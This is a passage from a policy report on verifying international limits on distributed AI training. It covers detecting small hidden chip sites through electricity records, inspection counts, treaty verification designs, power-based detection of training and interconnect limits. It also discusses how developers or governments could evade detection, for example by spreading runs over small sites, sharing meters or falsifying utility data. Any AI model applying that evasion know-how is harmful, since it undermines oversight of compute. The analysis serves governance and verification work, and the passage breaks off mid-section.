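Matching buildings and equipment are even weaker evidence that sites are training together. Amazon's data centres look alike because one company designed them, which is how Epoch AI recognised the buildings in Mississippi. Sites can also train together without matching chips. Thermal images don't help much either. AI chips tend to run day and night, so five busy campuses would probably give off the same steady heat whatever they were training.

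Microsoft owns both Fairwater sites and has linked them with a dedicated network, so an outsider could reasonably conclude that it intends to train models across both. But no satellite image could show whether it has done so.

The remaining sources of evidence are people and records inside the industry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that spreading training over many smaller clusters makes it harder for inspectors to find undeclared ones. According to the paper, whistleblower programmes and chain-of-custody records, which track each chip from one holder to the next, should remain useful even then. Custody records could show that one company holds the chips at all five campuses, but only someone who knows about the run could say that the campuses are training the same model.

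## Finding small sites through electricity records and inspections

Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 MW. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without registering them. A site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts (kW), nearly 400 times less than 10 MW, but it needs electricity day and night, and utilities record how much each customer uses.

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Dan Parshall of the Canary Institute works out how far a government could use electricity records to find undeclared AI chips in its own country, and how many buildings inspectors would have to visit where the records aren't enough. The study covers only completeness, meaning whether owners have declared all their chips, and not what the declared chips are doing.

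The five campuses in the example are far larger than the sites Parshall has in mind, and electricity records would mostly confirm what satellite images already show. The method matters more if strict limits on clusters lead a developer to spread a run over a hundred or more small sites.

### From the power plant to the meter

High-voltage lines carry electricity from the power plant to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Further substations lower it again and send the electricity out along feeder lines. The United States has about 200,000 feeders, which typically carry around 6 MW each. A small transformer near the customer lowers the voltage a final time, and a meter records how much electricity the customer uses. Businesses have about 20 million meters and industrial customers another million. Roughly 85% of the business meters are smart meters, which usually record consumption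 every 15 minutes or every hour.

Two figures from these records are enough for a first search:

average load = energy used ÷ hours

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

A shop that uses 50 kW for the ten hours it is open and 8 kW for the rest of the day has an average load of 25.5 kW, almost the same as a 16-chip AI site. But the shop's load factor, which is its average load divided by its peak load, is 0.51, while the AI site's is close to 1 because it runs at nearly the same power all day.

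A third check, called an energy balance, finds electricity that bypasses the meters. The energy entering a line must equal the energy that leaves it, so:

unmetered energy = energy entering the line − energy on customers' meters − losses in wires and transformers

Parshall tested this on a Caltech campus network that carries about 1 MW. After subtracting the metered buildings' load, the remainder typically fluctuated by 4 to 5 kW, so a 26 kW site switching on would usually stand out. But about once a day, ordinary equipment caused a jump of 19 kW or more. Nobody has published a similar test on a utility's feeder, where over a thousand customers may share the line.

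An energy balance can detect only unmetered energy. If an AI site pays its bills, its energy use appears on both sides of the balance and cancels out, so the utility has to check the site's own meter instead.

### Why a small AI site stands out

Sixteen H100s and their servers use about 16 kW, and cooling adds roughly 60%, bringing the total to 26 kW, or 1.6 kW per chip, as in the five-campus example. An average American household uses about 1.2 kW, so the site uses the same amount of power as about 20 homes. It would take up at least half the capacity of a typical transformer serving homes.

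Many businesses use this much electricity, but hardly any use it so evenly. Parshall estimates from a federal survey that 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW. Among 796 measured buildings averaging over 50 kW, only six, or 0.8%, had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a federal computer model of the country's commercial buildings, the share was nearly zero.

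Neither source is ideal, because the measured buildings mostly belong to universities and public bodies, and the model makes demand more uneven than it really is. Both counts also leave out buildings that average between 25 and 50 kW, the range that would include a 16-chip site. If the 0.8% held for all 943,000 buildings, inspectors would have to rule out about 7,000 lawful ones. That would take many visits, but most would not need to be repeated.

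Lawful AI equipment could make the search harder. About 116,000 buildings already had a server room in 2018, according to the federal survey. Parshall considers AI sites in homes very unlikely, partly because of the cooling they would need. But Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?* describes a plan by the start-up Span to install units with 16 Nvidia chips outside ordinary homes. Each unit draws about 12.5 kW at full power. According to ESS News' *Span and Nvidia to develop backyard AI data centers with batteries* (2026), the company manages the units as "always-on loads".

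Span plans to start with 100 homes and hopes to exceed a gigawatt, which would take about 80,000 units. At that scale, a utility could no longer treat high, steady use in a home as suspicious in itself. It would need a list of lawful units to compare with its records.

### British Columbia's search for stolen power

Utilities have already found hidden loads of about this size. In British Columbia, Canada, illegal indoor cannabis farms bypassed their meters to power their lamps. *Letter from Greg Reimer* (2016) reports that the provincial utility, BC Hydro, estimated the theft at 500 gigawatt-hours a year in a 2006 analysis and 850 in a later one, at an annual cost of $105 million.

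Parshall estimates from police files on seized farms that the lamps at each farm drew 20 to 32 kW, which implies 3,000 to 4,800 farms. If cooling and ventilation used as much power as one American model suggests, there were fewer, larger farms, perhaps 1,200 to 1,700. BC Hydro had been recording only about 430 to 590 thefts a year.

The utility then replaced nearly all its customers' meters with smart meters and set up an energy balance for its feeders. By December 2015 it had 9,116 measurement points on its lines and transformers, about six per feeder. Software compared the energy passing these points with the readings from customers' meters further along the line, and field crews inspected the places where energy was missing.

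BC Hydro's *Smart Metering program* credits the new meters with cutting electricity theft by more than 80%. Adrian Dix, an opposition politician, accused the utility of inflating its estimates of theft, which Reimer denied. A police sergeant told The Tyee (2018) that the meters had "definitely made it more difficult to steal power".

The feeder balance accounts for little of the fall in theft, because theft had been falling since 2012 and the balance came into use only in 2015. Most of the early improvement came from smart meters and from analysing individual customers and transformers.

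This is good evidence that a utility can find thousands of loads of 20 to 30 kW. It is weaker evidence that utilities could find AI sites, because the cannabis farms were stealing electricity. The theft gave BC Hydro a financial reason to look and left a gap in its accounts, and neither would exist if an AI developer paid for its electricity.

### Sacramento's screening of customers

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), in California, offers a closer precedent because it searched the records of paying customers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says that police asked SMUD several times a year to search the records of all 650,000 customers for signs of cannabis growing. SMUD gave them more than 33,000 tips about homes with high electricity consumption.

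Its threshold fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, according to EFF. The lower figure corresponds to an average load of 3.8 kW. A 16-chip site would use about 19,000 kilowatt-hours a month, nearly seven times the 2023 threshold.

The screening led to a long legal dispute. EFF and a law firm sued SMUD and the city in 2022 on behalf of local residents and a community group. One plaintiff, Alfonso Nguyen, says sheriff's deputies came twice and demanded to search the house for cannabis, which Nguyen says he had never grown. EFF says Nguyen's high electricity use was due to a spinal injury. The lawsuit also alleged ethnic targeting. Over about two years, the city imposed nearly $100 million in fines for growing cannabis at home, more than 85% of them on owners of Asian descent. Reason reports that SMUD officials maintained the law required them to give police the data.

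In January 2026, Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) found that the utility, SMUD, had broken a state confidentiality law by regularly giving police the names, addresses and consumption data of customers in whole zip codes. The court's accompanying *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) required SMUD to stop doing this without an "ongoing investigation" and to report back within 60 days. The court rejected a claim under the state constitution and the claims against the city.

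A search for AI sites would resemble the practice the court stopped, because officials would go through everyone's records without suspecting anyone in particular. But SMUD lost because of a statute, so California's legislature could probably allow such a search by amending it.

The search could also be much less intrusive than SMUD's. Its threshold was low enough to catch large houses with air conditioning, and one of its analysts admitted to using 3,500 kilowatt-hours in a month. A threshold close to 19,000 kilowatt-hours a month would exclude almost every home. Parshall adds that US constitutional protection against searches is weaker for businesses, which officials can inspect under administrative warrants.

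### Faster measurements and false alarms

Average load and load factor don't show what a computer is doing. More frequent readings might, because chips in a conventional training run alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a power meter at a data centre could detect this cycle. With at least two readings a second, their method detected 96% or more of simulated training runs and misclassified inference as training 1% of the time. They found that an operator could only partly hide the cycle, and that doing so took a lot of extra computing. They had no measurements from a real data centre, and other machines with a similar cycle would also be misclassified as training.

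Low-communication training doesn't remove this rhythm in power use, since the chips within each site still work in step. Parshall added recorded power use from real training jobs to measurements from two campuses and could often detect the jobs from outside the building. The signal was clearest at the building's own meter and grew weaker farther up the grid, where the line also supplied a larger amount of ordinary equipment.

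False alarms are the main obstacle to using this method across a whole country. Parshall's detector aimed for one false alarm per feeder per day, which would produce about six million a month across 200,000 feeders. Reducing that to one a month nationwide would require a rate roughly ten million times lower, and Parshall points out that nobody could test such a low rate directly. Most utilities also don't collect readings as often as the detector needs. For now, a national search would have to rely on 15-minute or hourly data and use faster meters only where there was already a reason to look.

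More frequent meter readings might eventually help show which sites share a training run, which satellites can't do. Sites training the same model could show changes in power load at the same times, when they pause to exchange updates. Parshall suggests comparing meter readings to find these matches but hasn't measured how well it would work, and no one has published power measurements from a low-communication run.

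Power readings are less useful for checking how much computing takes place inside a declared data centre. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing.

### How many inspections it would take

Direct detection through electricity records fails if an AI site shares a meter with a much larger business. Inspectors would then have to visit possible host businesses at random.

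Parshall assumes that a utility would notice a site using more than a fifth of its host's electricity. The host of a 16-chip site must therefore average at least 128 kW, and about 235,000 places in the United States do. The number of visits needed follows in four steps:

1. Call the number of possible hosts N, the number of hidden sites k and the number of visits n. Inspectors never visit the same place twice.
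2. The chance that they miss any particular site is 1 − n/N.
3. The chance that they miss all k sites is about (1 − n/N)^k.
4. If they want a probability p of finding at least one, this must equal 1 − p. Solving for n gives:

n = N(1 − (1 − p)^(1/k))

Parshall estimates that a developer would need 131 sites of 16 chips to complete 10^26 operations in two years. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to visit 2.3% of the 235,000 hosts, or about 5,300 over two years (about 2,650 a year).

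| Total operations | 16-chip sites | Inspections a year | If half the visits to a host miss the site | If inspectors don't know how large the sites are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,100 | 48,200 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,650 | 5,300 | 6,750 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 270 | 530 | 800 |

Smaller runs take more inspections to detect because they use fewer sites among the same number of hosts. A random visit has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of reaching a site that belongs to the 10^26 run, and a 1 in 18,000 chance for the 10^25 run. When there are many sites, a 95% chance of finding at least one takes roughly 3N/k visits, where N is the number of hosts and k is the number of sites in the run. A run with ten times as many sites therefore takes about a tenth of the visits.

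This is a serious problem for MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. A run of that size would need only one or two 16-chip sites. By the same formula, inspectors would need 90,000 to 110,000 visits a year for a 95% chance of finding a site. Random inspection is therefore much better at catching a frontier-scale run than at enforcing the treaty's limit.

Using larger sites wouldn't help the developer much, because few hosts are big enough. A site with 2,048 chips draws 3.3 MW, and fewer than a thousand hosts use five times that. Inspectors could cover them with about 330 visits a year. The treaty's memory limit would also reduce the inspections to about 1,170 a year, because a developer who complied with it would need 298 sites for 10^26 operations instead of 131.

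### Comparison with workplace inspections

Parshall compares these numbers with the roughly 30,000 inspections a year by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency. OSHA's *Commonly Used Statistics* lists 34,696 federal inspections for the 2024 fiscal year. Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026) reports that the agency had 846 inspectors in February 2024. That is about 41 inspections per inspector. At that rate, 2,650 visits would take around 65 inspectors, and 24,100 would take almost 600.

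The comparison shows that a government could run such a programme, though it makes the task look a little easier than it is. About half of OSHA's inspections respond to events such as complaints. Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026* (2025) counts 17,170 that the agency planned itself, which are closer to random visits. OSHA is also shrinking, and was down to 736 inspectors by June 2025. ISHN, a trade magazine, reports that the government's budget proposal included 24,929 inspections for 2026. Finding a 10^25 run alone would take nearly that many inspections.

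Whether 95% is the right target depends on what the developer has to gain. Parshall reasons that a rational developer will break the rule only if the chance of being caught is less than gain ÷ (gain + penalty). A 95% chance therefore deters any developer whose expected gain is less than 19 times the penalty, and a 99% chance raises this to 99 times. If inspectors don't know the size of the sites, raising the target to 99% increases the number of visits for a 10^26 run from about 6,750 to 9,800 a year. These thresholds are a little artificial, since no one can reliably estimate the gain from a frontier model, but the deterrent becomes much stronger with only about 45% more visits.

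If investigators found one site, the other 130 could continue the run using low-communication training. Investigators would have to trace them through the first site's equipment, network connections and staff. The staff may be the best lead, since Parshall estimates that each site needs about one repair visit a year. Electricians and the host's own employees might also notice something unusual.

### What the numbers assume

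The basic count assumes that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips. If inspectors find them only half the time, they need twice as many visits. Nobody has measured the real success rate.

Parshall also assumes that electricity records reveal every site that uses more than a fifth of its host's power. But a simple test, which flagged any customer whose monthly use rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months, missed 17% to 26% of the sites it should have caught. Adding the missed sites' possible hosts to the pool nearly doubles the number of inspections. If half the visits also fail, the total rises to about 10,000 a year for a 10^26 run and more than 90,000 for a 10^25 run. Parshall expects better screening methods to miss fewer sites but has not yet tested them.

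Newer chips gradually make this method less effective. A site that uses Nvidia's more recent servers to match the computing speed of 16 H100s draws only 15 to 18 kW. That is as much as 12 to 15 homes draw, so a site with its own meter would still stand out. But it could share the meter of a smaller business, and there are more of those to inspect.

Some of the assumptions favour the developer. For example, Parshall assumes the chips train with 8-bit numbers. At the slower 16-bit speed used in the five-campus example, the developer would need about twice as many sites, and inspectors would need about half as many visits. The two-year period makes little difference to inspectors' yearly workload. A developer could finish in one year with twice as many sites, but inspectors would then need only half as many visits over that year.

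Random selection also keeps the developer from gaining by guessing which kinds of business inspectors will choose, and keeps officials from picking targets by ethnicity, as the plaintiffs in Sacramento alleged they did. But inspectors would have to enter thousands of businesses that have done nothing suspicious. They could reduce that number by starting with places where they had other evidence, such as purchases of AI chips.

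Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power, which wouldn't appear in a utility's records. This is a limited problem for large sites, because their generators are visible and usually need permits, but a 26 kW supply is much easier to overlook.

### When the government is the suspect

All of this assumes that the government wants to find the chips and that its data have not been falsified. Parshall limits the conclusions to this domestic case. Under a treaty between rival states, the government itself might be running the hidden sites, and most of the method would then fail.

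A government that controls its utilities can change or remove a customer's records. The energy balance would not reveal this, because the same utilities supply the upstream readings. Foreign inspectors would also depend on national statistics for the number of possible hosts. If the government left some out, such as military bases, inspectors would miss any site there, however many of the others they visited. The government could also warn operators that inspectors were coming or delay the inspectors at the gate.

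Inspectors could install their own meters instead of relying on the government's readings. That might be practical at a few hundred declared data centres, but hardly on 200,000 feeders. Even if no records were falsified, foreign inspectors looking for a 10^26 run in a country like the United States would need permission to enter about 2,650 workplaces a year, nearly all of them unrelated to AI.

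## Verifying international agreements across many sites

Inspectors can't rely on a government's electricity records if that government may be training models in secret. A treaty between rivals therefore needs verification procedures that let each state check for itself whether the others are complying. Researchers have published several detailed designs. All are still proposals, and they differ in how fully they address the possibility that one training run could use many sites.

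### How the work grows with the number of sites

Verification has to establish completeness (the state has declared all its relevant chips) and correctness (the declared chips do what the state says they do). Neither is much use alone, because a full list of chips doesn't show what they are training, and even perfect monitoring of declared chips would miss a training run on hidden ones.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, breaks the problem down further. Inspectors would check that declared models and their outputs came from the declared work, that the models have the properties the rules require, that all computing at known data centres is accounted for, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large decentralised collections of chips. Only the last check concerns completeness.

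The amount of verification work depends heavily on the size of the sites. The world had roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. If they were all in campuses the size of those in the five-campus example, there would be about 500 sites. There would be 15,000 sites with 1,000 chips each, or more than 900,000 with 16 chips each.

For comparison, Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, say that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities and that the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. At two inspectors per site, 500 campuses would need about 1,000 inspectors, which seems manageable, but 15,000 sites of 1,000 chips each would need 30,000.

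Correctness is also harder to verify because inspectors have to work out which sites are training together. The number of possible pairs rises from 10 for five sites to 4,950 for 100.

### Four designs

Four detailed designs appeared between late 2024 and late 2025. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart consider how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's training. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to detect violations. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues ask which kinds of AI agreements between states are verifiable now and which would need years of preparation. MIRI's draft treaty puts many of the same ideas into legal text.

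| | Sites covered | Approach to distributed training | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Possibly even fairly small data centres | Track chips rather than buildings | Inspections could start at once, but most technical methods need years of research |
| Baker and colleagues | Operations using thousands of chips for several months | Search for large decentralised collections of chips as well as hidden data centres | Staff-based methods need little preparation, while devices need research with no fixed end date |
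| Harack and colleagues | Small data centres as well as large ones | Assume that it works with very little loss of efficiency | A few years of serious effort |
| Scher and colleagues (draft treaty) | Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Move chips into fewer sites and restrict research on the technique | 120 days to consolidate chips, and two to five years for secure monitoring on the chips themselves |

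Scher and Thiergart chose to track chips partly because distributed training lets many data centres work together as one. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could safely ignore sites too small for a large training run, as they normally could, because a group of sites with around 5,000 chips each might train a large model together. Each campus in the example has six times as many chips as one of these sites.

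Harack and colleagues chose pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions would still hold as the technology improved. They assume that distributed training will be efficient, that better algorithms will quickly make a given amount of compute more powerful, and that states will want to check even secret military uses of AI. Google's later results with Decoupled DiLoCo make the first assumption look less severe than it did in July 2025, and more like a sensible forecast.

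Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Under their proposal, states would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides had inspected and trusted. This separate centre would analyse confidential records without revealing them to either side.

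Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three would use security features built into the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three would use whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence services. Baker and colleagues think that each layer could verify compliance if states fully developed it, and that several together would guard against the failure of one. But external devices can only monitor chips that inspectors have found, so verifying a run spread over undeclared sites would rely heavily on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services.

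MIRI's draft treaty would instead require each state to keep its AI chips at few enough sites that monitoring them all is feasible, and the treaty's technical body could order further consolidation. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they were, so all five campuses in the example could remain open under monitoring. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move them into larger facilities but could still use them remotely.

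The draft would also restrict research into distributed training that could help someone develop superintelligent AI outside monitored sites. This might slow further improvements, but DiLoCo and its successors are already public. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored clusters to look for new methods. Developers might do prohibited research on hidden chips but still want a large monitored cluster for the final run, and the code for that run could reveal the research.

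### Checking a declared workload

Suppose a state has declared a training run and inspectors want to confirm that the chips really did that work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a method called proof of learning, in which a verifier repeats parts of the training. Combined with the accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose, the check would work like this:

1. The operator logs the code, the settings and the data used at each step, and regularly saves the state of the model.
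2. After training, the verifier picks some segments of the run at random.
3. For each segment, the verifier loads the saved state from its beginning and repeats the logged steps, in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model.
4. The verifier compares the result with the state that the operator saved at the end of the segment.
5. The verifier adds up the chip-hours of all the declared workloads and checks whether enough remain unexplained for a prohibited run.

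The five-campus run takes about 780,000 steps of 10 seconds each. If the developer saves the model every 100 steps, the run has 7,776 segments. Suppose that 1% of them are false. The chance that a random sample includes at least one false segment is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of false segments)^(number of segments checked)

Checking 300 segments gives a 95% chance of detecting a violation. These segments make up only 4% of the run, but checking them would take 1.8×10^25 operations, or 52 days at a trusted data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Saving the model ten times as often would make the segments shorter and cut the checking time to about five days. But the operator would have to store ten times as many copies, and even the original 7,776 copies of a trillion-parameter model would take up nearly 16,000 terabytes.

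Repeating segments of the declared work can show that it took place, but not that the chips did nothing else, so the accounting in step 5 is essential. The five campuses provide 324 million chip-hours over 90 days. A run of 10^26 operations would use about 22% of them, and a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 would use 0.2%.

Accounting therefore suits a limit near the frontier much better than it suits MIRI's limit. Power readings are too imprecise to reveal a missing 0.2%. Baker and colleagues list better estimates of a workload's expected power use as an open research problem. They also want tests for code and data designed to fool the recomputation.

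The accounting has to cover all the sites together. If each campus left 22% of its chip-hours unexplained, no single campus would have enough unexplained chip-hours for a run of 10^26 operations, but the five campuses together would. A verifier also needs one list of workloads for all the sites. Otherwise, an operator could report the same work at two sites and explain twice as many chip-hours as the work used.

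### Records from several sites

In a multi-site run, the verifier also has to check the exchanges between sites. Each campus would log every update it sent and received, and the sites' logs should match. Network taps could supply evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking. The device would help verify declared work, but the proposal doesn't deal with undeclared chips.

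Low-communication training can make part of the check easier. If the campuses synchronise every 100 steps, a verifier can repeat one campus's work between two synchronisations without repeating the other four's. The same 10,000-chip data centre would take about 10 days instead of 52 to repeat 300 such segments. The verifier would also check that averaging the five campuses' changes and applying the outer optimiser produces the next shared model, which takes very little computing.

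The last comparison can also reveal an undeclared site. If a sixth campus had contributed to the model, the updates from the five declared campuses wouldn't produce the parameters the developer saved. Checking whether a declaration is correct can therefore also show that it is incomplete, but only for a training run the developer has declared.

Missing records are a more serious problem. If one of five countries refused to hand over its campus's logs, the verifier could work out that campus's update from the other four updates and the result. But the verifier couldn't tell how the campus had produced the update or how much computing it had used.

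Asynchronous training, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, is harder to reproduce because the result depends on delays and breakdowns. To reproduce it, the verifier would need a record of which updates the central program merged, in what order, how it weighted them, and when each group received the new parameters.

Even then, the two results might not match exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different types of chip may add them in different orders. The verifier has to allow for small differences without making the tolerance so wide that false records pass. A run that combines several generations of chips would require either a trusted data centre with chips of each generation or a wider tolerance.

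### Detecting training from power use

An inspector may want to know whether a site is training before asking for its logs. Kimpson and colleagues tested a power-meter method that doesn't need the logs, or any cooperation from the operator beyond access to install the meter. They modelled conventional training as having a power cycle of about one second, with power falling by around 30% while the chips exchange results.

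The length of the cycle drifts as chips overheat or a slow component holds up the rest, so a search for one fixed frequency soon fails. Kimpson and colleagues used a method that engineers developed to follow moving sources with sonar:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, and compare each frequency with the typical level for that frame.
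3. Find the path from frame to frame that follows the strongest fluctuations, with a penalty for every change of frequency.
4. Report training if the path's score is higher than all but 1% of scores from simulated sites without a large training run.

score = (total strength along the path − penalty × total change in frequency) ÷ number of frames

The simulated sites also ran several small training and fine-tuning jobs, so the method had to pick out one dominant run among weaker signals. With 200 five-minute recordings of each kind, it found every large run when the frequency drifted moderately and missed a few only at larger drifts. A fixed-frequency test found 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those that drifted moderately. The new method also requires a fast meter, as its detection rate fell to 32% when the meter averaged its readings over a full second.

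A meter that tests every five minutes with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over longer periods, aiming for no more than one false alarm per thousand honest sites, however long the monitoring lasts. The combined test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days at honest sites. The most effective evasion they tested escaped this test for a full day in 13% of runs, but in small experiments, training an equally good model with that evasion took 93% more compute.

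The method should work about as well at each of five campuses as at one large one, because its performance depends on the share of the site's own load that comes from training. It found every run even when training made up only a fifth of the load. Verifiers would have to adapt it to very large models, though, because the example's 10-second steps correspond to 0.1 cycles per second, which is below the range that Kimpson and colleagues searched. They say a verifier could extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer frames.

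A meter can show that a campus is training, but not whether it is training the same model as another campus. It would also probably miss a campus that only generates attempts for reinforcement learning, because that work is inference. If a site is allowed small training runs, the meter would detect them but not show how large they were.

Measurements closer to the chips can be more detailed. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which a very fast sensor on one chip's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip, including some taken while training was hidden within declared inference. But a chip running alone doesn't have to wait for thousands of others, so these recordings can't replace a test at a full data centre. Fitting sensors to 150,000 chips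 would also be much more work than installing a meter at each of five campuses.

### Challenge inspections

Continuous monitoring covers declared sites. For suspected undeclared ones, MIRI's draft treaty provides for short-notice challenge inspections when inspectors receive credible information. A state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

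There is some precedent for twenty inspections a year. Rahman points out that the United States and Russia carried out 18 inspections a year of each other's nuclear facilities. A random search could take thousands of visits a year to find a training run spread over small sites, so with only twenty, inspectors would need good information about where to go.

The approval procedure looks like a greater weakness. All members of the treaty's Executive Council would have to agree to each inspection, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would still have its own intelligence and could treat the refusal as a reason for suspicion, but it would have no right to enter the site.

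A 24-hour delay is also long given the treaty's low limit, because one undeclared campus of the example's size could perform 10^24 operations in about 23 hours. The delay matters much less for runs of 10^26 operations or more, which would take the same campus over three months.

### Stopping a run at every site

Closing one site doesn't stop a run that uses fault-tolerant training. If the authorities closed one of the five campuses halfway through the 90-day run, the other four could finish it in 56 more days instead of 45, and this 11-day delay would be the main effect on the developer.

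Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across the whole suspected network. Visiting the sites one by one would give the operator time to react. Investigators must choose between acting quickly on the first site and waiting, while the run continues, until they have found the rest.

If the campuses were all in one country, five simultaneous challenge inspections would use up a quarter of its yearly quota. If they were in five countries, the quota would hardly matter, but five governments would have to admit inspectors and enforce a shutdown at the same time. A country outside the treaty would have no duty to do either. The draft allows sanctions in such cases and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force. Using force in several countries at once would be far more dangerous than disabling one site. One reason Scher and colleagues give for consolidating chips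 is that it would make them easier to disable.

The draft handles declared runs more simply. Anyone planning to train with more than 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility, and the technical body could later order a pause. For a multi-site run, that order would have to name every participating site, and inspectors at each would have to confirm that training had stopped.

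Technical controls might eventually make a coordinated shutdown easier. Rahman discusses a proposal under which chips would need a licence that expires after a set time, so authorities could stop a run by refusing to renew the licences at all its sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes schemes in which training could start only after all required parties had signed a cryptographic approval. Today's chips lack the licensing mechanism, and older ones could remain in use for years. A system that can switch off chips in several countries would also give great power to whoever controls it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

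### Staff, whistleblowers and intelligence services

More sites need more staff, and Rahman points out that any of them could report the run. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 39% with 50 people and 92% with 250. Real decisions aren't independent, and loyal or frightened staff may all stay silent, so these figures only illustrate how adding staff can make a report more likely.

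The extra staff would mainly help check that declarations are complete. An electrician could report an undeclared room full of AI chips without knowing what they were being used to train, and adding sites doesn't necessarily add many of the engineers who coordinate the updates.

Interviews could be more useful for finding out which sites work together, because the number of experts doesn't grow with the number of sites. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also proposes inspecting developers through interviews, documents, training records and possibly code. One such inspection could cover all of a developer's sites.

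Potential whistleblowers need protection and a reason to come forward. MIRI's draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent them from reporting violations, provide anonymous channels, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues leave payments as an option, since governments might object to a treaty that pays their citizens to inform on them.

Rahman proposes a programme that would pay informants who report unauthorised training runs. It is modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, uses the same idea but wouldn't cover unauthorised training runs.

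These programmes don't depend on new hardware, so governments could start them long before the technical layers are ready. Rahman expects them to be very effective against private developers but not against states, because a government can threaten its own employees and a foreign programme may not be able to reach them. In those cases, intelligence services would have to supply much of the evidence. The IAEA already relies on intelligence from governments, according to Scher and colleagues. Member states gave it information about Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and intelligence from other governments led it to seek a special inspection over undeclared plutonium production in North Korea.

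## Limits on data links between sites

The treaty checks described so far rely on detecting a prohibited training run and don't stop chips from joining it. An interconnect limit would make the run impractical by capping how fast data can pass between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips that exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a very slow connection to the outside. Such a group, often called a pod, could still answer users' questions, because text contains little data, but it couldn't send and receive gradients fast enough to contribute much to a large training run.

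A limit on data links would slow any training run that needed more than one pod, so an overseer wouldn't have to work out which sites were training the same model. The need to do so weakens most of the other tools. Inspectors also wouldn't need to see the developer's code.

### Training traffic and user traffic

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate both kinds of traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. One set of its 16-bit gradients takes up 1.3 terabytes. A pod that sends and receives one set every 10 seconds transfers more than 10^11 bytes per second. When the model serves users, each chip handles at most about 10,000 tokens per second, and a token compresses to about two bytes. For a pod of 72 chips:

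text traffic = 72 × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes = 1.4 megabytes (MB) per second

Training therefore needs roughly 100,000 times as much communication as answering users.

The difference shrinks as the group gets larger. Text traffic grows with the number of chips, while a gradient is the same size whether 72 or 30,000 chips calculated it. At the same rate, one campus in the five-campus example could produce up to 4.8 Gbit/s of text. Low-communication training of a trillion-parameter model across the five campuses needs about 1.3 to 6.4 Gbit/s per campus with 4-bit values. A cap at the campus boundary therefore can't block this kind of training without also restricting a busy inference service.

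To separate the two, the overseer would have to limit the data links into and out of small pods inside each campus. With 72 chips per pod, the five campuses would need about 2,100 limiters.

### Ways to build a limit

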